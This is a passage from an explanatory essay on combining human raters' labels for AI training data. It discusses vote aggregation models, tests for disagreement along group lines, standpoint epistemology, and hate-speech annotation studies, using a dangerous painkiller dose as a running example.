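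Forecasting is harder when raters have to rank several answers. Five answers can be ranked in 120 orders, and few people could forecast how common each order will be. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) adapts the method so that people can vote on and forecast parts of the ranking instead.

The wording of the question would also matter. If raters are asked which answer is "better", a gap between their predictions and the actual votes could show only that they misjudged one another's priorities. The method has worked on questions more like "Is the dose in A safe for this user?" A fair trial would use pairs with reference answers, including both ordinary pairs and pairs in which the longer answer is dangerous. It would count how many majority errors the predictions corrected and how many correct majority labels they overturned, since the overturned labels could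 easily outnumber the corrected errors if most pairs were ordinary.

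## Disagreement that follows group lines

Developers cannot tell from votes and forecasts on a single pair of answers whether a few dissenters are pharmacists or raters with a false theory. With votes on many pairs, they can check whether the same raters dissent together on the same kind of item, and whether they do so again on new items. This pattern is good evidence that the dissenters are not careless, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

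### Testing for a pattern

Suppose a panel judges 100 pairs of medical answers, and two raters each dissent from the majority on 20 pairs. If their dissents were unrelated, they would dissent together on about four pairs (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), and the probability of twelve or more joint dissents would be less than 1 in 100,000. But twelve joint dissents may mean little if some pairs are harder than others. If both raters guess on the same 40 confusing pairs and side with the majority on the rest, they will dissent together on about ten pairs.

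Confusing items tend to lower agreement both within a group and between its members and outsiders. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by dividing the agreement within the group by the agreement with outsiders. If members agree at 0.60 among themselves and at 0.45 with outsiders, the ratio is 1.33. A ratio of about 1 means that the group makes little difference. A ratio below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with one another, which suggests that the raters divide along some other line.

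To check whether chance could explain a result, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the group memberships among the raters, leave everyone's answers unchanged, and recalculate the result each time. A real group's result should stand out from nearly all the shuffled ones. Testing twenty groups at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm by chance, so the researchers also report results corrected for the number of tests.

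Prabhakaran and colleagues found groups with significantly different judgements in two datasets, one of which contains safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 104 people. But such findings can depend on how raters are grouped. In an earlier study they cite, safety ratings hardly differed by race or gender alone, but did differ between combinations of the two.

The shuffle test shows that a pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the items already rated, and a check on new items shows whether it lasts. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tested whether classifiers could identify annotators from their labels and explanations on items held back from training. Single annotations were an unreliable guide, but averages over many annotations by the same person were much clearer. One dissent on one painkiller question therefore can't reveal a pattern, even if the dissenter judges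 very consistently.

### One true label for each group

NUTMEG, a model by Ivey and colleagues, estimates group differences and rater carelessness together. Like MACE, it assumes that a rater labelling an item either tries or follows a personal habit, but it allows the item's true label to differ between groups. It also assumes that a rater who tries always reports their group's label. Developers supply the votes and each rater's group, and the model estimates each group's labels and how often each rater tries.

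Suppose four raters from one group choose A and a fifth rater, from another group, chooses B. If the fifth rater tries 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, she reports her group's label 95% of the time, so the odds that her group's label is B are 19 to 1. The four votes for A do not affect these odds, because the model assumes no connection in advance between one group's labels and another's. For the same reason, the model can estimate how often she tries only by comparing her labels with those of others in her group. If she never labels the same item as any of them, there is almost no data for that estimate.

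Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew every group's true labels. They created 150 raters, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels, so each rater supplied about 17 on average. They varied how often the two groups' true labels differed, from never to always, and how often raters answered at random, from 0% to 25%.

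As the groups' labels diverged, majority vote, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two related models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer who relied on MACE could mistake careful raters for poor ones because their groups disagreed.

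NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's labels fell by an average of 4.22% as random answering rose from 0% to 25%. The model also overestimated how often the groups differed when they rarely did, so a small estimated difference may be larger than the real one.

Small groups are a bigger problem. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items get no label from the minority and about two fifths get only one. NUTMEG can estimate the missing labels from other items that the majority labelled the same way, but these estimates reflect the minority's general tendency rather than its view of the particular item.

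In a second simulation with five labels per item, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of raters. A group that made up 10% would have needed more than 15 labels per item to match that. Missing labels alone could explain most of the difference, because five random raters include nobody from the larger group 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and fifteen include nobody from the smaller one 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Recruiting more members of the small group would be cheaper than adding random raters.

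These simulations are a favourable test of the model because the data follow its assumptions. They also leave out shared error, since a simulated group can't be wrong when its "true label" is whatever its members believe.

### Results on real ratings

Ivey and colleagues then used the POPQUORN dataset, in which people of known age, gender, race and education rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. They cleaned the training labels with NUTMEG and trained a language model to predict how each group would label a text. They compared its predictions with labels from people who had supplied none of the training data.

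For politeness, the NUTMEG labels gave better predictions than majority vote, MACE or the original labels. This suggests that the groups' differences recur among new members. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that raters differed as individuals. For example, some found an encouraging remark offensive if it contained vulgar language, while others excused an unkind one if it seemed sarcastic.

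Even the politeness result shows only that NUTMEG helps predict what a group will say. A developer may need nothing more for politeness, but a model could predict perfectly how two groups would judge a dose and still be wrong about the dose itself.

Grouping raters by demographics also works badly for the pharmacy worker. If the developers group raters by age or gender, most members of her group will know no more about blood thinners than anyone else. NUTMEG will then take the group's majority label as its true label and count her dissent against her, just as MACE would.

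### Groups formed from the votes

Developers can instead group raters by their votes. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters on the items both have labelled, then use a standard clustering method to group raters who agree. On Nigerian Pidgin posts labelled by sentiment, this sorted eleven raters into groups of three, three and five. The method needs no personal information about the raters, so it could in principle group three who know about drugs but have nothing else in common.

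The researchers tested their approach on 40 datasets in 18 languages and report that models trained on the groups' labels generally did better than models trained on majority labels. The size of the gain is hard to judge because some of the majority-label models seem to have learned almost nothing. On Nigerian Pidgin posts, the score rose from 23.5 to 71.8 out of 100, but 55% of the posts were negative, so a model that called every post negative would score about 23.7. On Hausa posts labelled for emotion, the majority-label model worked properly and the gain was smaller, from 69.0 to 71.6.

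Belay and colleagues set the number of groups in advance, usually at three. The clustering method will return that many groups even if the raters differ only by chance. Members of each group will also tend to agree more with one another than with outsiders, because the method groups raters by how much they agree. A shuffle test on the same items therefore can't show that the groups reflect more than chance, so developers need to form the groups on one set of items and test them on another.

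Even when groups pass this test, it doesn't show which group to believe. Belay and colleagues scored their models against the majority's labels, so a group that saw something the majority missed could only lower the score.

### Different thresholds or different knowledge

Raters who dissent together may have noticed something that others missed, or they may judge the same thing more strictly. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* looks for evidence of this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and 42.6% of these disagreements were only between "hateful" and "offensive".

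On those posts, HateXplain measured how far two raters' highlights overlapped by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. The average overlap was 0.586 for raters who chose different labels and 0.568 for raters who chose the same one, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.770). If dissenters had missed the offending words, their overlap with the others should have been lower. The result therefore suggests that raters saw much the same content but had different thresholds for calling it hateful rather than offensive.

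That inference is reasonable but limited, because two people can highlight the same words and understand them differently. A rater who knows that a phrase is a coded threat will highlight it, and so will a rater who takes it for a crude joke. In the painkiller case, all five raters might highlight the dose, four because it makes A useful and the pharmacy worker because it is dangerous.

The same pattern can arise within one person. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story, then repeated the task months later. The reader put the boundaries in much the same places but changed many of the labels. This is only one reader on an unusual task, but it shows that two people who highlight the same passages and label them differently need not have different fixed thresholds.

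Differences in threshold should produce a pattern across many items. If raters agree on which comments are worse and differ only in where they draw the line, the strictest rater will call every comment sexist that the most lenient rater does. Figures from Bazaid and Zubiaga allow a rough check. Their three Moroccan raters each called between 33.2% and 55.3% of comments sexist. If thresholds were the only difference, the raters would split on 22.1% of comments, the gap between those two rates, but they split on 34.8%.

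Slips could account for some of the extra disagreement, since raters across the study changed their own label on 6.6% of repeated comments. Some could come from raters who noticed different things or understood them differently. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the wide gap between the raters' rates, because every rater scored at least 95.3% on check items. But Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that those items were clear cases, so high scores on them are weak evidence of who judges borderline comments well.

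Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited the three Moroccan raters for their shared background. NUTMEG would therefore treat them as one group with one true label for each comment, and would attribute all disagreement among them to raters who weren't trying.

### A pattern does not show who is right

The three tests separate careless dissent from consistent dissent, but they give the same results for knowledge as for a shared mistake.

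| Reason for the dissent | Do the dissenters dissent together? | On which items? | Again on new items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Only by chance | Any | Not consistently |
| A different threshold | Yes | Borderline ones | Yes |
| Knowledge that others lack | Yes | Those that require it | Yes |
| A shared mistake | Yes | Those that trigger it | Yes |

Suppose three raters in a large pool have worked in pharmacies and correctly reject answers that recommend taking a certain painkiller with a blood thinner. In a second pool, three raters have learned from the same outdated handbook and wrongly reject answers that recommend a safe drug combination. Each trio dissents as a group, only on questions about the combination it rejects, and does so again the next month. If the votes in the two pools are the same, NUTMEG will give both trios the same labels and the same high competence scores.

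Developers can tell from votes alone whether the same people repeatedly dissent on the same kind of item. To tell whether that dissent is also informed, they need other evidence, such as reference answers for that kind of item or a reason to expect the group to know more.

The majority's judgements can be as consistent as the dissenters'. If length sways most raters, they will prefer long answers month after month and agree with one another more than with the few raters it doesn't sway. A developer who trusted the dissenters because they were consistent would then have to trust the majority too.

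A pattern still gives developers some useful information. Suppose a developer first thinks a dissent is 60% likely to be careless, 20% likely to reflect knowledge and 20% likely to reflect a shared mistake. A clear pattern all but rules out carelessness, so the chances of knowledge and of a shared mistake each rise to about 50%. The dissent is now much more worth investigating, but the developer has no more reason than before to favour knowledge over a shared mistake as the explanation.

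In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, the language model GPT-5.6 Terra repeatedly labelled religious advice about women's modesty as sexist when most raters did not. Among its errors, the researchers identified 35 such comments that two other models had classified correctly, and all three raters had judged 23 of them not sexist. One comment described the hijab as an obligation for Muslim women, not a choice. The researchers say their data can't show whether the model is biased against religious content or interprets gender norms differently from the raters. The raters' unanimity doesn't settle the question either, since they could share an assumption about modesty that affects how they apply the definition of sexism.

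### Does majority vote suppress minorities?

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues call majority vote a primary site of demographic discrimination and argue that models that treat raters as "noisy sensors" mistake differences of perspective for error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, finds the same assumption in Dawid–Skene and related models.

Arithmetic supports the charge. If a fifth of raters belong to a group that sees an item differently from everyone else, that group will win the vote on about 6% of random five-person panels but only about 0.04% of 25-person panels, so adding raters makes its position worse. Random errors fall on different people from one item to the next, but here the majority outvotes the same people nearly every time.

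Munir and colleagues also cite a study in which changing the make-up of a panel altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. They describe data workers who fear losing their pay and so give the answer they think the client wants. Where that happens, the recorded votes show less disagreement than there really is, and a test for disagreement along group lines may find nothing because the dissenters didn't record their real judgements.

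Methods meant to preserve dissent can still lose it when researchers combine or evaluate the predictions. The HateXplain researchers trained a model with a separate output for each of 106 raters, then, as they acknowledge, averaged the outputs into one prediction. On disputed posts, that prediction matched the majority's label 54.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a model trained on majority labels. But this comparison counted agreement with a minority rater as an error.

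The case for separate labels is most convincing for the tasks Munir and colleagues emphasise, such as judging toxicity, where they say that "no universal truth exists". When two groups differ only in their values or thresholds, a single majority label misrepresents the smaller group, and separate labels are more accurate.

The objection to recording separate labels for each group is that they leave factual disputes unsettled. If one group of raters calls a dose of a painkiller safe and another calls it dangerous, one group is wrong, because the dose will either harm the user who takes it or not. The group that is wrong may be the minority. Recording both answers treats an error as a point of view and gives the chatbot no basis for deciding what to tell the user.

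An example in *The Consensus Trap* itself supports this reply. Munir and colleagues cite research on medical data in which supposedly reliable labels concealed technical flaws, such as hospital logos that served as clues to the diagnosis. A separate label for each group of raters would not correct such a flaw. Developers would need to find out which patients were actually ill.

Separate labels are still useful in factual disputes because they preserve evidence of disagreement that majority labels remove. For example, a developer who sees that the same three raters reject every answer about one drug combination would know to ask a pharmacist about it.

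When a dispute about offensive language mixes facts with values, developers should first settle the facts, such as what a phrase means to the people who use it. Separate labels make sense for any disagreement that remains.

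## Knowledge from experience and from training

A developer who sees only the votes cannot tell three pharmacists from three raters who learned from the same outdated handbook. Without reference answers, the developer needs another reason to expect dissenters to know more than the majority, usually their experience or training. Philosophers have debated what people learn from experience under the name of standpoint epistemology, which holds that a person's social position can affect what she can know.

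### What standpoint epistemology claims

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, imagines a planner hired to make a city block accessible to people with physical disabilities. The planner is officially the expert, but if she has no disability, someone who has one may know better what needs changing. Toole breaks the theory behind this idea into three claims.

1. Knowledge is situated. What people are in a position to know depends partly on social facts about them, such as their gender or material circumstances. In an earlier definition, Toole limits this to certain propositions, so the claim need not cover arithmetic. Someone who often experiences sexism, for example, may notice it where others don't.
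2. A standpoint is an achievement. Kristen Intemann, whom Toole quotes, holds that people don't acquire one just by occupying a social position. They need "critical awareness of how power structures shape or limit knowledge". Alison Wylie likewise describes a standpoint as something people struggle for.
3. A standpoint can give an advantage on particular subjects, above all the workings of oppression. Sandra Harding argues that research which starts from the lives of marginalised people raises questions that others overlook, and produces knowledge that is "less partial and distorted".

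People achieve a standpoint through what feminists call consciousness-raising. They meet, compare experiences, and work out what those experiences have in common and why. A standpoint in this sense consists of concepts and skills, so one member of a group can have one while another doesn't.

Toole explains the advantage using terms from the debate about peer disagreement. Someone has an advantage over another person, and so is not her peer, if she has more evidence on a question or is more competent to assess it. For example, a diner who never looked at the restaurant bill lacks evidence about the total, and one who has drunk too much wine is less able to work it out.

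According to Toole, a marginalised social position can bring both kinds of advantage even without consciousness-raising. People in that position encounter more mistreatment and learn to notice recurring patterns. They may also have to keep track of how more powerful people see things, an idea that goes back to W. E. B. Du Bois. If so, they should be good at predicting the majority's vote, which is the skill the surprisingly popular method relies on.

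Consciousness-raising gives people new concepts. Toole's example is colourism, or discrimination by shade of skin. Someone who has the concept is more likely to notice that light-skinned Black actresses get more roles than dark-skinned ones. Toole compares this to medical training. A patient reads in her file that she has anxiety, a raised heart rate and a flushed face, and concludes that she has panic attacks, while her doctor infers high blood pressure from the same file.

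### Does oppression itself give an advantage?

Tilton (2024) says in *That's Above My Paygrade* that standpoint theorists widely reject the idea that any member of an oppressed group automatically knows best. Critics often take the theory to mean this. One problem with the idea is that it cannot explain why some marginalised people sincerely accept the ideologies that harm them.

Lidal Dror asks whether living under oppression itself gives people an advantage, or whether the advantage comes from things that tend to go with it, such as relevant experience and a motive to understand. He concludes that the oppressed tend to have an advantage but that others can in principle gain it too, except for claims whose truth depends on what an experience is like for the person who has it. Toole cites his warnings that marginalised people can misunderstand their own situation or have motives not to see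 it clearly. She accepts that the advantage is not guaranteed, but thinks the tendency is real.

Dror's view suits developers better than a general rule about groups, because they can ask what a rater has seen and why she would have paid attention to it. Group membership may still help where they can't find this out. The Cardiff University blog post *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* suggests that social location can be a proxy for sources of knowledge that nobody can observe. It also points to Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's distinction between elite and non-elite members of oppressed groups, which shows how rough the proxy can be. A wealthy immigrant, for example, may know little about how landlords treat poor immigrants.

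Dror's exception matters for questions about how a remark feels to its target, since only the targets can report this directly. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether emotion also gives the oppressed an advantage. A rater's alarm at a phrase might well help her notice a threat that others miss, but harmless phrases can also cause alarm, so she would still need to say what caused hers.

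Standpoint theorists disagree about whether outsiders can achieve a marginalised group's standpoint. According to Tilton, Sharon Crasnow holds that they can't, and Patricia Hill Collins holds that only Black women can have a Black feminist standpoint. Harding explicitly disagrees. Intemann seems to imply that a standpoint requires marginalisation, and Wylie does not discuss the question.

Tilton argues that outsiders can achieve a standpoint if they make the effort. If only the oppressed could achieve one, and nobody could understand their oppression without it, then no outsider could ever understand that oppression. She thinks this is implausible and a convenient excuse. One of her examples is Kate Manne's book on misogyny, which concentrates on straight, white women who are not transgender, because Manne thought she would inevitably get other women's oppression wrong.

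This dispute affects what a developer can do with a rater's dissent. If Tilton is right, the dissenting rater can explain what she noticed, and the others can learn to see it and check it, but if Crasnow is right, they may have to take some insights on trust. Tilton's view is more plausible for most labelling tasks, because people who have never come across a coded insult can learn what it means from someone who has, even if they will never be its target.

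Toole sides with Tilton. She holds that belonging to a marginalised group is neither necessary nor sufficient for a standpoint, and that consciousness-raising is both. But she admits that it is hard to say who has achieved a standpoint, and offers only clear cases, such as the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists in the 1970s. This is a serious gap for anyone recruiting raters. If a developer decides that a rater has a feminist standpoint because she labelled a comment sexist, the developer can't then use her standpoint as evidence that the label is right.

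### Standpoints and demographic boxes

Standpoints are one of four reasons that Fazelpour and Fleisher give for valuing disagreement in AI development. Another is that people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and skills, and share more of what they know when they expect others to think differently. The third is that open argument pushes each side to give reasons and look for evidence. Finally, disagreement is itself a warning, so if raters split over one kind of post, developers should be less confident in a system trained on those labels.

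A particular dissenter may know more than the other raters because of a different background or standpoint. Disagreement is also a more general warning, since it should lower confidence even when the dissenter is wrong. Argument helps mostly when raters exchange reasons, or at least expect to, and most raters work alone.

Fazelpour and Fleisher object to treating a demographic category as a standpoint. Suppose a few raters recognise a hateful post because they have lived with such language and worked with others to understand it, but the majority outvotes them. Adding people from the same demographic group may not help, because the new raters may not have done that work. Developers may even become overconfident because their panel now looks inclusive.

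Suppose 30% of a targeted group would recognise a coded insult, compared with 5% of everyone else. The chance that a panel of five includes anyone who recognises it is 83% if the raters are group members, compared with 23% if they are outsiders. But the chance that at least three of the five group members recognise it is only 16%, so a majority vote would usually still label the insult harmless.

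Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, whose members are more likely to have the relevant standpoint. This is sensible, but an organisation's members also talk to one another and may share mistakes or have a stake in the result. Fazelpour and Fleisher do not claim that every minority view should be preserved, and they expect social background to make little difference to routine tasks.

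### A test for a dissenter's knowledge

These arguments suggest three questions about a dissenting rater: what she could know, why the other raters would lack that knowledge, and whether it bears on the item being rated. The answers have to be more specific than "she has a different perspective".

| Dissenter and item | What she could know | Why others would lack it | Does it bear on the item? |
|---|---|---|---|
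| Former pharmacy worker, on a dose | The painkiller is dangerous with a blood thinner | They have no training in drug interactions | Yes |
| The same worker, on an answer's friendliness | How customers react at a pharmacy counter | They have not worked at one | Hardly |
| Speaker of Egyptian Arabic, on a comment | What a phrase implies in Egypt | They grew up with another dialect | Yes, if the comment uses the phrase |
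| Member of a religious minority, on a post about tax | Nothing that anyone has named | No explanation | Unknown |

Naming the knowledge is useful mainly because someone can then check it. The notes to DISI's podcast episode *From where we stand* describe an example that Toole discusses. Indigenous communities in Australia have long known that certain birds spread fire to flush out prey. They could know this when others didn't because they had the opportunity to observe the birds. But the claim is about the birds, so anyone who watches them for long enough can test it.

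Passing the test makes knowledge more likely but doesn't prove it. Suppose a developer thinks a dissenter is equally likely to know that a combination is dangerous or to be mistaken, and that 60% of people who know about the danger have worked in a pharmacy, compared with 20% of those who wrongly believe in one. If the developer then learns that she has worked in a pharmacy, the chance that she knows rises from 50% to 75%. She might still have got her belief from the outdated handbook, so the developer should look up the combination before changing the label.

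The equivalent check for a whole group of raters is whether they distinguish cases better than others do. Suppose outsiders flag 40% of threatening posts and 10% of similar-looking harmless posts. If community members flag 80% of the threats and 10% of the harmless posts, they know something the outsiders don't. If they flag 80% of the threats and 50% of the harmless posts, the gap is 30 percentage points for both groups, and the community members may just have a lower threshold for flagging. A higher average harm rating is compatible with either explanation.

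### What older studies of hate speech can establish

Early studies found that labels depended on who produced them, but had more difficulty showing whose labels were better. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Zeerak Waseem (2016) compared crowd workers' labels for tweets with those of feminist and anti-racist activists. The crowd workers called more tweets hateful, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better. The activists plausibly knew more about racism and sexism, which suggests that knowledge can make people flag less. But a classifier can also perform better because the labels it was trained on are more consistent, so its performance is weak evidence that those labels are correct.

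In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in African American English. This is closer to a test of informed judgement, because raters labelled tweets differently in the same task once they had a relevant fact. Words that sound insulting in one dialect can be friendly in another. But some raters may also have changed their labels to avoid seeming prejudiced, and a speaker of the dialect can be offensive too. To show that the new labels were more accurate, researchers would need to know what the individual tweets meant to the people who wrote and read them.

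Patton and colleagues (2019) compared how community members and graduate students labelled social media posts by young people in Chicago, and examined where the two groups disagreed. The community members may recognise a street name, a dead friend's nickname or a line from a local song that a student would take for a threat. Others can verify whether a line comes from a song, so such disagreements can show better knowledge, though disagreement over how aggressive the same line sounds can't show this by itself.

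Larimore and colleagues (2021) studied how annotators' race affects their labels of racist language. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) summarises the result as white annotators being far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. Calling one group less competent assumes there is a correct answer, but a difference between the two groups' labels doesn't show which answer is correct. Black annotators' experience of racism is a good reason to expect them to recognise more of it, though that reason is independent of the labels.

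Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that whether a text is hateful has a correct answer, whereas offence is a personal reaction that only the rater can report. Sexism and racism depend on stereotypes that a society shares and that researchers can document. A claim that women need protecting may please one reader and annoy another, but on this view it expresses a sexist stereotype either way. A minority of raters with relevant experience can therefore be right when the majority is wrong. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labelling hate and offence separately, recruiting people with relevant experience, and letting raters say when they lack it.

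The distinction is helpful because it makes part of a vague question answerable with evidence. People can still agree that a stereotype exists but disagree about whether a particular sentence expresses it. Cercas Curry and colleagues also cite Harding for the view that raters are largely competent only within their own lived experience, regardless of training. That is stronger than the position Tilton attributes to Harding, which allows that outsiders can achieve a standpoint. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that it is probably impossible to recruit someone with the right standpoint for every item, or even to know what that would require.

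In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a model that predicts how individual raters would judge a text and which group the text targets, then uses both predictions to estimate how members of that group would rate it. The model improved on a baseline by 22% at predicting individual ratings and by 33% at predicting how much raters vary. Raters' demographic details and their opinions about online content helped to predict their ratings, and asking about their online experiences reduced the need for demographic details.

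These gains show that the model predicts opinions well, but an accurate prediction of opinion is the right answer only to some questions. If developers want to know whether a text offends the group it targets, the group's reactions are the answer, and outsiders who vote "not offensive" are guessing about other people. To find out whether a post repeats a false claim about that group's crime rate, developers need to check the crime figures rather than rely on the group's ratings.

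### An experiment on lived experience

An experiment in *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) separates who raters are from what they have in mind when they judge. The researchers recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate posts that might or might not be hateful. They wrote 30 posts, ten each on immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality. None contained slurs or calls for harm. One read, "We keep importing poverty and then wonder why poverty doesn't go away." Each rater judged the ten posts on one topic on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful", which produced 1,040 ratings.

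Half the raters had a background relevant to their set, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion, and half did not. Within each half, some raters had a conversation before they started and others went straight to the posts. The conversation stage, which the researchers call AXLE, had three parts:

1. The rater read a short story about a public dispute. Those in the immigration set, for example, read about a town meeting on housing for undocumented migrants.
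2. A language model asked about the rater's own life in up to five turns. Its instructions covered seven areas, including class, language, race and disability, but told it never to list them.
3. The model turned the rater's answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words. The rater reviewed it and could reopen it while judging the posts.

Raters with a relevant background found the posts more relevant to their identity or experience than other raters did (3.38 against 2.97 out of 5), but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.61). The conversation made a clearer difference. The 60 raters who had it gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the 44 who didn't (p = 0.029). They chose "clearly harmful" for 17.3% of their ratings, compared with 9.5% in the other group, and gave 25 of the 30 posts a higher average rating.

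The study doesn't show that background makes no difference. Raters with a relevant background averaged about 3.04, and the rest about 2.91. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, with 52 raters on each side, the study can't rule out a true difference as large as the conversation's 0.34 points. The recruitment categories were also coarse. In the gender set, being female was enough to count as having relevant experience, and across the study seven raters selected for lacking direct experience said they had some.

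Agreement fell after the conversation. The researchers measured the spread of labels on each post with entropy, which is 0 bits if everyone chooses the same label and about 2.3 bits if the five labels are equally common. Average entropy rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 means chance level, fell from 0.111 to 0.066 overall. It fell in the religion and gender sets but rose slightly in the immigration set, from 0.082 to 0.096. Alphas this low are unsurprising, since the researchers wrote the posts to divide people with different experiences.

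The researchers also studied 240 written explanations from 24 raters. Raters appealed to their own experience, group or familiarity with a way of talking in 50.8% of the explanations they wrote after the conversation, compared with 20.8% of those written without it. The share of explanations based only on the literal wording fell from 40.8% to 12.5%. Raters recruited for lacking relevant experience changed the most, and they often drew on parts of their background that the recruiters had not asked about. In the gender set, for example, some mentioned their class or the region where they grew up.

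Whether experience of losing work counts as relevant knowledge depends on the post. It could help someone interpret a post about a working-class man who loses his job to a "diversity hire", but it has little bearing on a post about women's sports. Several raters gave a lower harm rating because they had never come across the hostile language that a post might echo. That is a poor reason, because coded language seems innocent to people who don't know the code.

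### Did raters say what seemed expected?

Munir and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the higher harm ratings. Raters who have just discussed their lives in a study about lived experience may infer that the researchers want them to find harm. Psychologists call this kind of cue a demand characteristic. The control group did not receive it, because its introduction did not mention lived experience and its background questions came after the ratings.

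The researchers' main evidence against this explanation is that agreement fell. They argue that labels should have become more alike if the conversation had pushed everyone towards one expected answer. The argument has some force, but it assumes that the pressure affects everyone equally. For example, ten raters might all start by giving a post 3 out of 5. If five of them then sense that they should look more concerned and change their rating to 4, the average rises to 3.5 and agreement falls, although nobody has noticed anything new in the post.

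The differences between topics help a little to explain the results. On posts about gender alone, the average harm rating barely moved (2.94 to 2.88), while entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. A simple push towards higher ratings wouldn't produce that pattern. On posts about religion alone, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 and the spread stayed about the same. That would happen if such a push affected most raters, but also if most raters had recognised a hidden meaning. Each comparison uses only six posts.

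Carelessness is a less likely explanation. Raters wrote explanations of almost the same length with and without the conversation (62.7 and 62.5 words on average), and the time they spent on each post did not differ significantly. But the language model may have influenced some raters. In a sample of 12 conversations, five of the accounts the model wrote contained something the rater's words didn't support. Two raters ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence.

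Even if expectations played no part, the experiment would not show that the conversation made raters better informed, because it had no reference answers. The rise from 2.78 to 3.12 could mean that raters detected more harm, lowered their threshold or became more suspicious. Munir and colleagues do not claim greater accuracy, because they aimed to capture a range of readings. A follow-up could pair posts that use a documented code with similar posts that are known to be innocent. It would be good evidence of knowledge if the conversation raised only the ratings of coded posts, whereas an equal rise for both would probably mean that it had changed raters' thresholds or their idea of what the researchers wanted.

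### Asking raters what they cannot judge

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked people for this kind of reflection while they were rating. Thirty crowd workers judged the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for beauty products. They then highlighted passages, tagged each with parts of their identity that had affected their judgement, and explained why. The researchers interviewed five of them afterwards. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much the questions changed the ratings.

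One rater first called the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection she noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak perfect English. Her objection passes the test better than most examples in the literature because she named a specific feature, and anyone can check both the wording and whom it excludes. It also supports Tilton's view that people can pass on what they notice, since a monolingual rater could easily follow her reasoning.

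Some raters acknowledged gaps in their knowledge. One admitted that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. A developer could respond by giving her vote less weight on an item about wheelchair access, much as Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest. But people may not recognise all their gaps, and raters who admit to one could be more careful than those who claim to have none.

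The identity tags were less reliable than the explanations. One woman criticised the beauty advertisement mainly for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage "Gender", so a developer who kept only the tag would have lost her reason. The questions were also emotionally difficult for some raters. In interviews, one man described returning to difficult childhood memories, and a white woman said it was awkward to think about her privilege. Others gave minimal answers, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice not to put in more effort. Asking only for the fact that matters to the item would spare raters some of this discomfort and effort. A question such as "Have you heard this phrase used before, and by whom?" can be more useful than asking raters to describe their identity.

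### What training adds and what it distorts

Professional knowledge needs the same test, because a qualification is also only a proxy. Toole draws on Alvin Goldman's account of expertise, in which an expert has both extensive knowledge and the skill to apply it to new questions. Having the job doesn't guarantee either. For example, a pharmacist who has spent ten years in management may know less about current doses than a newly qualified colleague.

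Expertise in one part of a task also does not cover the rest. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of red-teaming, in which people try to make an AI system behave dangerously. Testing a system for biological risks takes technical knowledge, an understanding of what malicious users can do and experience of attacking such systems. A biologist who disagrees with a security specialist may know more about whether a recipe would work but less about whether anyone could get the system to reveal it.

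Experts can also go wrong by using knowledge that others lack but that doesn't bear on the question. Aroyo and Welty's medical experts were asked to label only what the sentence about haemophilia expressed, but they read a causal link into it, and their training had given them all the same reason to do so.

Training can spread factual errors in a similar way. If five pharmacists learned from a guideline that has since changed, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the guideline itself. A patient who takes the blood thinner may have received a newer warning with last week's prescription. She knows far less about drugs than they do, but she can tell them what the warning says, explain why they might not have seen it and show them the leaflet.

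A developer choosing experts therefore has to decide how to treat minority views within a profession. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, note that where there is robust evidence, representing each view equally can give unfounded outlying views too much weight. If 95 pharmacists in 100 consider a combination safe, a panel with one pharmacist from each side would make a settled question look open. But if the 95 all rely on the old guideline, a panel that reflects the profession's views will repeat its mistake. The developer should ask the pharmacists which guideline they used and when they last checked it before counting how many are on each side.

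## Reasons, discussion and adjudication

When a dissenting rater gives a reason, a developer can check her evidence instead of having to judge her reliability. If a pharmacist says which guideline she used, for example, the developer can look it up. In the painkiller case, the pharmacy worker might refer the other four raters to what the leaflet says about blood thinners.

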